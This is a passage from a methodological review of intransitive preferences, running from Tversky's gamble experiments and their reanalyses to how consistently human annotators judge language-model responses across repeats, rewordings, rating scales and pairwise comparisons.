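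Ranyard and colleagues repeated the test with more accurate methods and rejected weak stochastic transitivity for three of the eight, which replaces the 1985 count. They also fitted the additive difference and threshold models to each participant. Let d be the number of steps between two gambles in Tversky's list, from 1 to 4. In their simplified additive difference model, the log odds of choosing the larger prize are a straight line:

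log odds = a₀ + a₁d

If the line crosses zero between one and four steps, the person usually takes the larger prize for close pairs and the better chance for distant ones, or the reverse, and the person's majority choices form cycles. For Participant 1 the best line is 2.52 − 0.98d, which predicts choosing the larger prize 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% of the time at gaps of one, two, three and four steps. The threshold model has one constant for gaps below the threshold and another for gaps above it. For Participant 1 it predicts choosing the larger prize 74% of the time at one or two steps and 33% at three or four.

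The table gives p-values for each test. A p-value is the chance of getting data at least this far from the model's predictions if the model were true, and a model is conventionally rejected when the value is below 0.05. The last column shows which model had the most support in a Bayesian comparison.

| Participant | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality | Additive difference | Threshold | Most support |
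|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.12 | Additive difference, with cycles |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Additive difference, with cycles (weak) |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | <0.01 | Additive difference, with cycles |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.01 | Additive difference, with cycles |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | Threshold, with cycles |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | <0.01 | Additive difference, with cycles |
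| 7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.29 | Same preference for every gap, no cycles |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 | Additive difference, no cycles (weak) |

Participant 1's percentages violate six triangle inequalities, but only by small amounts, and the p-value for the test is 0.34. For gambles a, c and e, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, where the limit is 1. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.17, so a person who switched between transitive orders could easily produce a sum that high by chance.

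Participant 3's choices are harder to attribute to noise. This student chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time, which gives a sum of 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35. Participant 6 also reached 1.35, on gambles a, c and e. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that Tversky started with 18 volunteers, so one significant result could be a false alarm. Even two would not be remarkable, since 18 tests at the 5% level produce about one false alarm on average.

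The Bayesian comparison is less favourable to transitivity. Ranyard and colleagues found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for Participants 1 to 6, and against the triangle inequality for Participants 1, 3 and 6. Participants 2, 4 and 5 could still have had transitive preferences that kept changing.

### Replications with unscreened participants

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without screening them. They raised the prizes to 2007 values, which ranged from $22.40 to $28.00, and added a second set of gambles with equal expected values and a third with gift certificates as prizes. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in each set, for a total of 818 choices including practice and unrelated gambles. The software put other choices between repeats of a pair to make earlier answers harder to remember.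 At the end, each student played one chosen gamble for real.

With Tversky's gambles, four of the 18 students had percentages that broke a triangle inequality, but only one, Respondent 16, did so significantly. With the equal-value gambles, eight students broke one, and again only Respondent 16 did so significantly. Nobody did with the gift certificates. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that two significant results among 54 sets of data are no more than chance would produce. That is true of the total, but both results came from the same person, each with a p-value below 0.01, so they are less likely to both be false alarms.

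The experiment also shows that counting cycles is misleading. For each set of gambles, each student had 200 chances to form a cycle of three choices. With the equal-value gambles, Respondent 13 produced 49 cycles, almost exactly the 50 expected from coin-tossing, yet this student's choice percentages satisfied every triangle inequality. Respondent 16 produced only 29 cycles with Tversky's gambles but violated the triangle inequality significantly.

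Birnbaum and Gutierrez used far more people and far fewer repeats. Each participant saw every pair twice, with the positions of the gambles swapped the second time. Among the 417 people in the first group, 14 produced Tversky's predicted cycle for a, c and e the first time and 28 the second time, but only five did so both times. Five others repeated the opposite cycle, and 220 repeated the transitive order e, c, a, which ranks the gambles by their chance of winning. In the group of 327 who saw prizes 100 times as large, one person repeated the predicted cycle and another repeated the opposite one.

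These counts led to an estimate that between 1% and 5% of people who saw the chances as numbers were truly intransitive, but the estimate depends on how well the model describes errors. The fit wasn't perfect. Under the model, about eight people in the first group should have repeated the predicted cycle, but five did. One reason is that some people are much more careless than others. When Birnbaum and Gutierrez split the group by consistency, the less reliable half erred about eight times as often, and the estimated share of intransitive people was 3%. Another reason is that some reversals weren't random. On the choice between a and c, 61 people picked whichever gamble came second both times, and 32 picked whichever came first both times.

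The estimate is small but not zero. Among the 361 people who saw the chance of winning only as part of a disc, the model fitted very badly when it included no intransitive people.

Ranyard and colleagues reach a much higher figure from Tversky's data and four replications, including the one at Illinois. The five studies began with 116 people, but two followed up only those who passed a screening, so the percentages here are for the 77 people in the other three, which tested everyone. For 24 of the 77, or 31%, the simplest model that fitted well had cycles in its majorities. Those 24 could still include people who switch between transitive orders. For 11 people, or 14%, the best model also broke the triangle inequality, which no mixture of transitive orders can do. In the Bayesian analysis, that second count is 20, or 26%. The 11 were unevenly spread across the studies: none came from the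 Illinois replication, six from the 29 people in a study by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, and five from the 30 in one by Kalenscher and colleagues.

Part of the gap between these percentages and Birnbaum and Gutierrez's comes from differences in method. Ranyard and colleagues ask which model best describes a person's choice percentages over many rounds, and a model with cycles can come out best even when a transitive one would also fit. Birnbaum and Gutierrez count only cycles that people hold throughout a session, and they estimated the rate for only one set of three gambles.

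Ranyard and colleagues could predict who would produce cycles in these replications, which is the strongest sign that the cycles aren't only noise. In two studies, they used each person's choices in one part of the experiment to predict cycles in another, which would not work if the cycles were only random error. They used the Illinois students' choices among the equal-value gambles to predict their choices among Tversky's gambles, and Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's participants' choices under time pressure to predict their choices without it. A model with cycles fitted best for 9 of the 16 people they had predicted to be intransitive, but for only 4 of the other 31.

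Across all five studies, the additive difference model explained the cycles better for 23 people and the threshold model did for two. Neither model was clearly better for the other nine. Most people whose choices formed cycles therefore seem to have weighed the size of the differences rather than ignoring small ones.

### Does each choice stand alone?

Regenwetter and colleagues' test treats a person's 20 answers to a question as independent draws from a mixture of orders that stays the same throughout. Birnbaum checked this assumption using their data. If it held, two rounds of choices should be equally similar whether they were close together or far apart. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds that were further apart were less alike, with a median correlation of −0.58 between distance and agreement. If each student were equally likely to show either direction, the probability of 15 or more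 showing this one would be 0.004.

Birnbaum also reports an experiment in which a few people's choices perfectly matched one transitive order for at least two rounds of 20 choices each, and later perfectly matched the opposite order for at least two rounds. Birnbaum and colleagues found a similar drift in 2016 with a different kind of gamble. At first, many participants chose gambles that were plainly worse than the alternative, but this became much less common as the experiment went on.

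Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defended the independence assumption by arguing that Birnbaum's later tests have unknown false-alarm rates and don't replicate within the same participant, and that he had passed over an existing test with known properties. Their argument weakens the case against independence for any one student, but it doesn't explain why so many students drifted in the same way.

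Regenwetter and colleagues also replied that Birnbaum's approach has a similar weakness, because he assumes that people's preferences stay fixed within each round and change only between rounds (reply reprinted in Guo, 2018, *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*). They give the example of a person who is always in one cycle or its opposite. If she switches cycles one choice earlier than the researcher assumes, her answers can look like three rounds of transitive choices.

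They also argue that a researcher can't realistically collect enough data from one participant to test many options using complete patterns of answers, and so must either use percentages alone or test only a few options. With three gambles, 67% of all possible combinations of percentages satisfy the triangle inequalities, so passing shows little. With five gambles only 5% do, but there are 1,024 possible patterns of answers in a round. Birnbaum would need 256,000 choices from one person to see each pattern 25 times on average, while a test on percentages needs 250 to see each pair 25 times.

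### The power of the tests

A test may rarely reject transitivity because it has too little power to detect violations. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of percentages that break the triangle inequality, with 20 choices per pair, and their test correctly rejected the inequality 76.6% of the time. But randomly chosen sets tend to break it by a wide margin, and real people may break it only slightly. If Participant 1's true percentages were the ones Tversky recorded, an experiment of the same size would often fail to detect the violation. Small samples can also create false cycles. When choices are close to 50–50, the majority can easily flip by chance, and a test of weak stochastic transitivity can reject it far too often.

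A good fit to transitive orders doesn't rule out an intransitive rule, either. In their reply to Birnbaum, Regenwetter and colleagues fitted a mixture of 111 lexicographic semiorders, some of them transitive, to the same data. They could reject it for only three of Tversky's eight participants and nine of the 18 Illinois students, so for several people both explanations fit. Guo later fitted a version of this mixture based on differences between the gambles rather than ratios. It was compatible with the data from all eight of Tversky's participants, while the mixture of transitive orders was compatible with all but Participants 3 and 6.

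### The people who remain intransitive

Tversky's Participants 3 and 6 look intransitive on both tests of percentages and in the Bayesian comparison. Nobody can apply the true-and-error model to them without the original choices, but the Illinois data allow a closer look. Birnbaum singles out Participant 4 in that study, who chose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 85%, and c over d 80%, but d over a 80%. This student produced the complete four-gamble cycle in 12 of 20 rounds. If the choices were independent and came from transitive orders, the chance of the cycle in any round would be at most 32%, and 12 or more cycles in 20 rounds would occur less than 1% of the time. Birnbaum is cautious because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, and this was the most striking case. The same student's triangle inequality test gave a p-value of 0.09.

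Researchers disagree about how such people choose. Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested Tversky's explanation with two choices between gamble R, which pays $7.25 or $1.25, and gamble S, which pays $4.25 or $3.25. In the first choice, both gambles have a 5% chance of the larger payout, and an estimated 95% of participants prefer S. In the second, both have a 95% chance of it, and an estimated 7% prefer S. Someone who compares gambles one attribute at a time should ignore the chance, because it is the same for both gambles, and choose the same gamble each time. Yet of the 37 people who met Tversky's screening criterion, 26 switched from S to R on both presentations. *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) reports four further experiments in which, again, most people combined chances and prizes and very few showed the predicted cycles.

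These results count against the additive difference model as well as the lexicographic semiorder, even though the additive difference model fits Tversky's participants well. The two findings come from different people and different gambles, so both could be right.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that the cycles come from a visual illusion. If two discs look the same, a person will take the larger prize, and she will notice the better chance only when the discs differ more. Her choices can then form a cycle even if she weighs chances and prizes transitively. This would explain why more undergraduates met Tversky's screening criterion when they saw only discs (27 of 160) than when they also saw the percentages (10 of 161).

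## Asking the same annotator again: repeats, rewordings and rating scales

Birnbaum and Gutierrez could estimate how often people err when choosing between gambles because they asked everyone each question twice. Developers who collect judgements of text seldom do this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets contain no suitable repeats, because the same person rarely judges the same output again. There is therefore little direct evidence of how often annotators agree with themselves when they repeat a pairwise comparison of text, and the clearest measurement comes from only ten people.

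### Exact repeats

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether chatbot users prefer answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, along with personal details and recent events. A language model answered each question twice, once with some of this information and once without. The participant then said which answer she would rather receive. She could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say they were about the same.

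Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They had preferred one of the answers in each of these pairs the first time.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people had some advantages over an ordinary annotator. They were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had selected the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory made the largest difference. But the same model wrote both answers in a pair, so the two may have been close in overall quality.

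With only 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 78% if they are treated as independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because only ten people made them. The gap between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction, but a gap at least that wide would occur about 17% of the time if strength made no difference. Someone choosing at random the second time would match 17 or more of the 29 "slightly better" choices about 23% of the time. The researchers nevertheless dropped the "slightly better" judgements and built their reward model on the 291 pairs with a clear preference. That may have been sensible, but 29 repeats are weak evidence for it.

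### What 68% agreement implies

Suppose an annotator makes her usual choice on a pair with probability p each time she sees it. She agrees with herself if she makes the usual choice twice or the unusual choice twice, so

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The ten participants' agreement therefore fits an annotator who makes her usual choice 80% of the time. To go from any agreement rate r back to p, the formula is

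p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

It gives 85% for the "much better" choices and 71% for the "slightly better" ones.

The calculation assumes that p is the same for every pair and every person, which is surely false. If an annotator instead always gives the same answer on 36% of pairs and chooses at random between the two options on the other 64%, her retest agreement is still 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%, but she makes her usual choice only 68% of the time on average. These two cases are the extremes, so for any mixture that produces 68% agreement, the average rate of the usual choice is between 68% and 80%.

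The calculation also assumes that the second judgement is independent of the first. An annotator who remembers her earlier choice may repeat it to be consistent, which makes her look more reliable than she is. A lasting habit, such as favouring the answer on the left, has the same effect if the answers keep their positions when the pair is repeated. If her standards drift between sessions, she looks less reliable, even though she may have been consistent within each one.

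Ties could matter more than any of this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counts a repeat as a match when the participant prefers the same answer both times, so the 24 failures may include people who moved to "about the same" as well as people who changed sides. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If the same share of the repeats were ties, they would account for about 13 of the 24 failures. Participants would then have chosen the same side in 51 of about 62 repeats with a clear preference, or 82%, which implies a usual-choice rate of 90%.

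The distinction between agreement and the usual-choice rate also affects how to judge a reward model. This study's model predicted participants' clear preferences with 72.8% accuracy, and participants repeated their "much better" choices 73.9% of the time. A model could still score well above 73.9%, because a retest compares two noisy answers, while a model's prediction need not be noisy. If p is 85%, a model that always predicted the participant's usual choice would be right 85% of the time.

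The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is more often than these ten people agreed with themselves. The two figures come from different people judging different material, so they don't settle whether individual inconsistency explains most disagreement between annotators. If both came from one task, they would suggest that it does.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the opposite pattern when annotators rated how similar two responses were instead of saying which was better. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Different annotators agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.47 for overall similarity, so they apparently had consistent but different views. This suggests that long responses don't by themselves make judgements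 unstable. Perhaps deciding which response is better is harder to repeat because it requires a trade-off between several qualities, though the study did not test this.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests monitoring annotators by checking whether they repeat their own answers, and even tying their contracts to the result. It assumes that a fully committed annotator will seldom contradict herself. By that standard, many of the people who judged answers to their own questions would look uncommitted.

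An unstable choice can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can defensibly train on that preference. They worry about annotators who have no preference at all, and about choices that vary systematically with something a model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question.

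### Repeated and reworded prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Annotators in both gave scores on a scale of about 100 points, so the results are only indirect evidence about pairwise comparisons. An annotator might score a polite greeting 50 one day because it is unremarkable, and 100 the next because nothing is wrong with it. She has changed how she uses the scale, but she might still prefer that greeting to a rude one every time.

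In PRISM, people scored the responses they received from language models. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They found them using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. In 136 of the 683 pairs (about 20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

Not all of these are real inconsistencies. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65. In the rest, the responses differed at least slightly, so the different scores may have been justified. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of her similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a far larger pool of pairs matched by prompt alone, so many of those pairs probably contain different responses to the same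 prompt.

For a stricter test, they kept only the cases with the same prompt, response and model. The 44 remaining cases had an average gap of 35 points. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

They then sorted the 44 cases by likely cause and classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning scores from someone with no real preference. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 57% doesn't apply to annotations in general, because all 44 cases were selected for score differences of at least 15 points, and exact repeats with similar scores were left out. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes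 are among consistent answers.

The classification is also partly circular. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. The researchers decided that nobody could have one about greetings and similar small talk, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. The finding that generic content produces non-attitudes therefore follows largely from that criterion.

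The evidence on rewording comes from the second dataset. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, without seeing any response. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged that three of the seven pairs made equivalent requests. On these three pairs, annotators gave 281 pairs of ratings:

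| Difference between the two ratings | Share |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

The most extreme example involved two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One annotator rated the first request 100 and the second 0.

The paired prompts may not be equivalent. In one pair, one prompt asks which degrees are most common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the other asks where its current chief executive studied. Someone who worries about privacy could reasonably distinguish a question about a group from one about an identifiable person's education. In another pair, both prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, but one specifies that nobody will exploit them and the other asks for detailed steps.

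A bigger problem is that PluriHarms has no exact repeats to use as a baseline. If annotators had rated the same prompt twice, some of those ratings would also have differed by more than 30 points. The 16.7% therefore includes an unknown amount of random error, along with real differences between the prompts and any effect of wording.

The other four pairs are closer to a pairwise comparison, because Ghafouri and colleagues had decided beforehand which prompt was more harmful. In 31 of 392 pairs of ratings (8%), the annotator rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. For example, one annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version. Getting the order wrong by that much is harder to explain as a shift in how someone uses the scale, although she may have confused its two ends.

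The best-known result in the paper, that filtering annotators flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, doesn't come from rewordings at all. It uses what the paper calls an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of an annotator's ratings within one topic / variance expected in a random set of her ratings of the same size

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a topic as across topics. Removing annotators with high ratios flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, according to the main text. The number depends on the filter, and an appendix lists 17 flipped prompts under one version of the filter and 11 under another. Annotators with ratios below the median rated harm about 13 points higher on average than those above it.

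But different prompts on one topic can deserve different ratings. An annotator who gives 10 to an innocent question about passwords and 95 to a request for malware will tend to have a higher ratio than one who rates every cybersecurity prompt 80. The ratio may therefore penalise people for paying attention to the details of each prompt. Because the people with high ratios were also more lenient, removing them would change many verdicts even if they were all perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

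They also consider whether inattention could explain their results, and report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. The exact repeats give them some support, since a 90-point swing on a repeated greeting is hard to interpret as a preference. How common such swings are is unknown.

### Choosing and pricing

An annotator's answer might also depend on the form of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic's classic experiments on preference reversals asked people about pairs of gambles, one offering a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and an 18% chance of $50 are both worth $9 on average. Many people choose the first gamble when picking between the two, but name a higher price for the second when valuing each separately.

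The opposite reversal, in which someone chooses the large prize but puts a higher price on the good chance, is much rarer. If people were only making random errors, the two reversals should be about equally common. The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people who have to name one start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the chance of winning it, whereas the chance counts for more when they choose.

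Rating a response resembles pricing a gamble, because the annotator considers one response and gives it a number. Comparing two responses resembles choosing between two gambles. To show a similar effect with text, researchers would need the same annotators to rate and compare the same responses. The contradictions between ratings and comparisons would also have to be more frequent than those found when annotators repeat the exact same task, or be mostly in one direction.

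### Rating responses and comparing them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Some workers rated each response separately from 1 to 7. Others saw both responses together and chose one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item and counted the higher-rated response in a pair as the winner.

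| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs. In three-quarters of those disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of all pairs, but that is 34% of the pairs where both produced a winner. They agreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of ties and wins.

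Of the 26 workers, 13 gave the ratings and the other 13 made the comparisons, so the disagreement between the two formats partly reflects differences between people and doesn't show that any one worker was inconsistent. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the same format. They compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1%. The format may still have some effect, because combined judgements from three people on each side should agree somewhat more than one person does with three. But most of the disagreement between formats seems to be the usual disagreement between different workers judging the same pair.

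The disagreements also lack a clear direction. According to the abstract, workers favoured denser responses when rating and more accurate ones when comparing. But in an example in the body of the paper, the workers who compared the responses favoured the denser one, and those who rated them marked it down. Both could be true of different pairs, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found a one-sided pattern.

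In a further test, workers saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. The winners by these ratings differed from the winners by separate ratings 58% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. That is plausible, but they did not collect separate ratings a second time to see how often those would disagree with the first set.

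The language model in the study provides a cleaner test of format because the same judge answered both ways. GPT-3.5-Turbo, set to its least random mode, rated and compared responses for about 42,000 pairs. Its verdicts in the two formats matched 42% of the time, and when it named a winner in both, it named opposite winners in 38% of cases. Random variation between runs can't explain much of this disagreement, so the format itself changed the answers of an LLM judge of that generation. This doesn't show that format has the same effect on people or newer models.

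The evaluation format also affected how the systems compared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared responses with those of a stronger OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9%. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained model's picks improved on ordinary Alpaca responses by about 4 points and the rating-trained model's by about 5. The evaluation format can therefore create or remove an apparent advantage, although the reversal in order is too small to mean much.

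### When the same people do both

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed the main weakness of that design. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and used 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic. Each annotator rated individual responses from 1 to 5 and also compared the same responses in pairs, with an option for no preference. Annotators did the two tasks at different times and saw the items in a different order.

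The annotators reached the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time. In 28% of cases they preferred one response in one format and gave a tie in the other, and in 12% they preferred opposite responses. The size of the preference correlated at 0.55 between the two formats.

Changing the annotator affected verdicts at least as much as changing the format did. Two annotators who compared the same pair reached the same verdict 59% of the time and preferred opposite responses 19% of the time. A single annotator who switched from rating to comparing reversed her preference less than 19% of the time. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the items on which annotators disagreed most, agreement between formats rose only from 60% to 62%. They conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure related but different things.

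That conclusion also lacks a baseline, because nobody repeated a task in its original format. Some of the 40% mismatch must be ordinary inconsistency, but we can't tell how much. In the study of chatbot memory, people who repeated the same comparison failed to prefer the same answer 32% of the time. The tasks and the treatment of ties differ too much to subtract that figure from the 40%, but it suggests that a large part of the mismatch could arise without any effect of format.

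Ratings and preferences matched much more closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators rated the helpfulness of two responses on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The difference between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. The gap between 0.90 and 0.55 is probably due more to the designs than to the annotators.

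| | Who gave both judgements | Timing | What the comparison uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Different people | Separate tasks | Combined answers of three people |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | The same people | Separate tasks | Each person's own answers |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | The same people | One after the other in the same task | Combined answers, without outliers |

In HelpSteer2-Preference, each annotator stated her preference just after rating both responses, so she could remember her ratings, and contradicting them would have looked like a mistake. Wang and colleagues also filtered and averaged the preferences, much as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The filtering raised a standard measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging will also raise the correlation between ratings and preferences. The correlation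 of 0.90 is therefore good evidence that the finished dataset is coherent, but little evidence of whether an annotator asked a few days later would make a choice that matched her ratings.

Even under these conditions the two formats weren't interchangeable. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases. This need not be a contradiction, because a five-point scale is coarse and two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is a little better. The task also didn't allow ties, so annotators had to choose one. Many of the mismatches that Bansal and colleagues and Dsouza and Kovatchev found, with a tie in one format and a winner in the other, could have the same explanation, but cases where the two formats gave opposite winners are harder to explain this way.

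Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on helpfulness ratings and on pairwise preferences for the same responses. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch on the preferences scored 91.5, or 92.7 when stronger preferences counted for more in training. Training the ratings model further on the preferences, weighted in the same way, raised its score to 93.7. With carefully filtered data, the choice between ratings and comparisons made little difference, and the small gain from using both suggests that each contains some information the other lacks.

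## Cycles in annotators' judgements of text

An annotator can contradict herself without seeing the same pair twice. If she compares three responses in all three possible pairs, her choices either fit a ranking or form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes checking for cycles instead of asking the annotator to repeat her judgements. This check depends less on how tired or careless she has become by a second round.

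### Counting one annotator's cycles

The procedure is to find every triple of responses for which one annotator judged all three pairs, then compare the share that are circular with the 25% expected if the annotator chose at random.

With n responses there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so five responses give 10 and twelve give 220. Nobody has to inspect them one by one. In a transitive triple one response beats both of the others, and in a circular triple none does. A response that wins w comparisons beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up gives the number of transitive triples, and the rest are cycles:

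d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all responses

In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − d / d_max

Here d_max is the largest possible number of cycles, which is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. The coefficient is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

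Suppose an annotator compares five responses in all ten pairs. Her choices follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E, except that she picks E over A.

| Response | Beats | Wins | Triples in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Three of the ten triples are cycles (A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E), so d = 3. With five responses, d_max is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

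One odd answer lowered the coefficient from 1 to 0.4. If her odd answer had been to pick B over A, her choices would have fitted the order B, A, C, D, E, and the coefficient would have stayed at 1. The coefficient is therefore very sensitive to a surprising choice between responses that are far apart, but a single slip between neighbours doesn't change it.

Five responses are also too few to draw strong conclusions about one annotator. Someone choosing at random would average 0.5 and score a perfect 1 about 12% of the time. With eight responses, random choices would produce a perfect score about once in 6,700 attempts.

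Published rates of intransitivity don't all use the same denominator. Some studies report the share of all triples that are circular. Others look for chains, in which A beats B and B beats C, and report how often A also beats C. A chain is broken if C beats A instead. A transitive triple contains one unbroken chain, and a circular triple contains three broken ones. If c is the share of circular triples, the share of broken chains is therefore 3c/(1 + 2c). For an annotator who chooses at random, the expected share of circular triples is 1/4, which corresponds to half of all chains being broken.

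### Trained judges of web pages

The clearest figures for individual judges of text come from web search. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked six Microsoft employees experienced in judging search results which of two web pages was more relevant to a query. They used 51 queries with about 12 pages each and did not allow ties. When an assessor preferred page A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C over 99% of the time on average, and at least 98% of the time for every assessor. This means that, on average, at most about 0.3% of triples can have been circular. They report that an earlier study by Rorvig also found relevance judgements to be transitive.

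An annotator who errs on 20% of all pairs would produce cycles in 16% of triples, and only 64% of her chains would hold. The assessors did far better, probably in part because Carterette and colleagues deliberately chose queries whose pages had already received a range of relevance labels, which would have given many pairs an obvious winner.

An assessor whose choices are noisy can still produce few cycles if most of the pages differ clearly in quality. Suppose she has an order for 12 pages, errs 20% of the time on pages that are neighbours in that order, and never errs on pages further apart. Only the ten triples of consecutive pages can form a cycle, and each has a 4% chance of doing so, because she must get both neighbouring pairs wrong. She would average 0.4 cycles in 220 triples, and 99.5% of her chains would hold. Yet she would repeat her choice on neighbouring pairs only 68% of the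 time, the same rate as the chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A result of 99% is therefore compatible with very unreliable choices between pages of similar quality.

The procedure also made it easy to be consistent. The page an assessor preferred stayed on the screen, and the next page appeared beside it, until the preferred page had been compared with all the others. She saw the same pages repeatedly and took a median of 2.9 seconds per choice. Carterette and colleagues raise the possibility that assessors memorised a page or formed an impression of it, and choices did take longer, 3.9 seconds, when a page was new. An assessor who compares remembered impressions is using something close to one score per page, and scores can't form a cycle. Pages she marked "Bad" were not shown again, so they couldn't be part of any later cycle.

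The material also differs, since relevance to a search query is a narrower question than the overall quality of a long response. By Tversky's theorem, choices based on a single attribute are always transitive. Relevance wasn't strictly a single attribute here, though, because the guidelines also instructed assessors to consider how far they trusted the site and how easily they could find the relevant content. Nobody has measured how much the gaps, the memory and the material each contributed.

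The assessors were far less consistent with each other than with themselves. When one preferred a page, another agreed about 76% of the time. If all of that disagreement had come from random errors that were equally likely on every pair, about 12% of triples would have been circular. So the assessors either held different but stable views, made their errors mainly on close pairs, or remembered their errors and repeated them.

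### Pooled labels and ties

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, repeated the exercise with online workers. They used 12 queries with 12 documents each, collected at least three judgements for every pair, and combined them by vote. Each worker judged only a small part of the material, so different workers usually judged the three pairs in a triple. No single worker judged enough triples to analyse, so the results describe the workers' collective judgements.

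When workers had to pick a winner, 96% of all triples were transitive, with a range of 91% to 100% across individual queries. The other 4% were circular, which is more than ten times the rate for the trained assessors but far below the 25% expected by chance. The extra cycles could have come from careless workers, or from workers who were each consistent but disagreed with one another, as in Condorcet's example.

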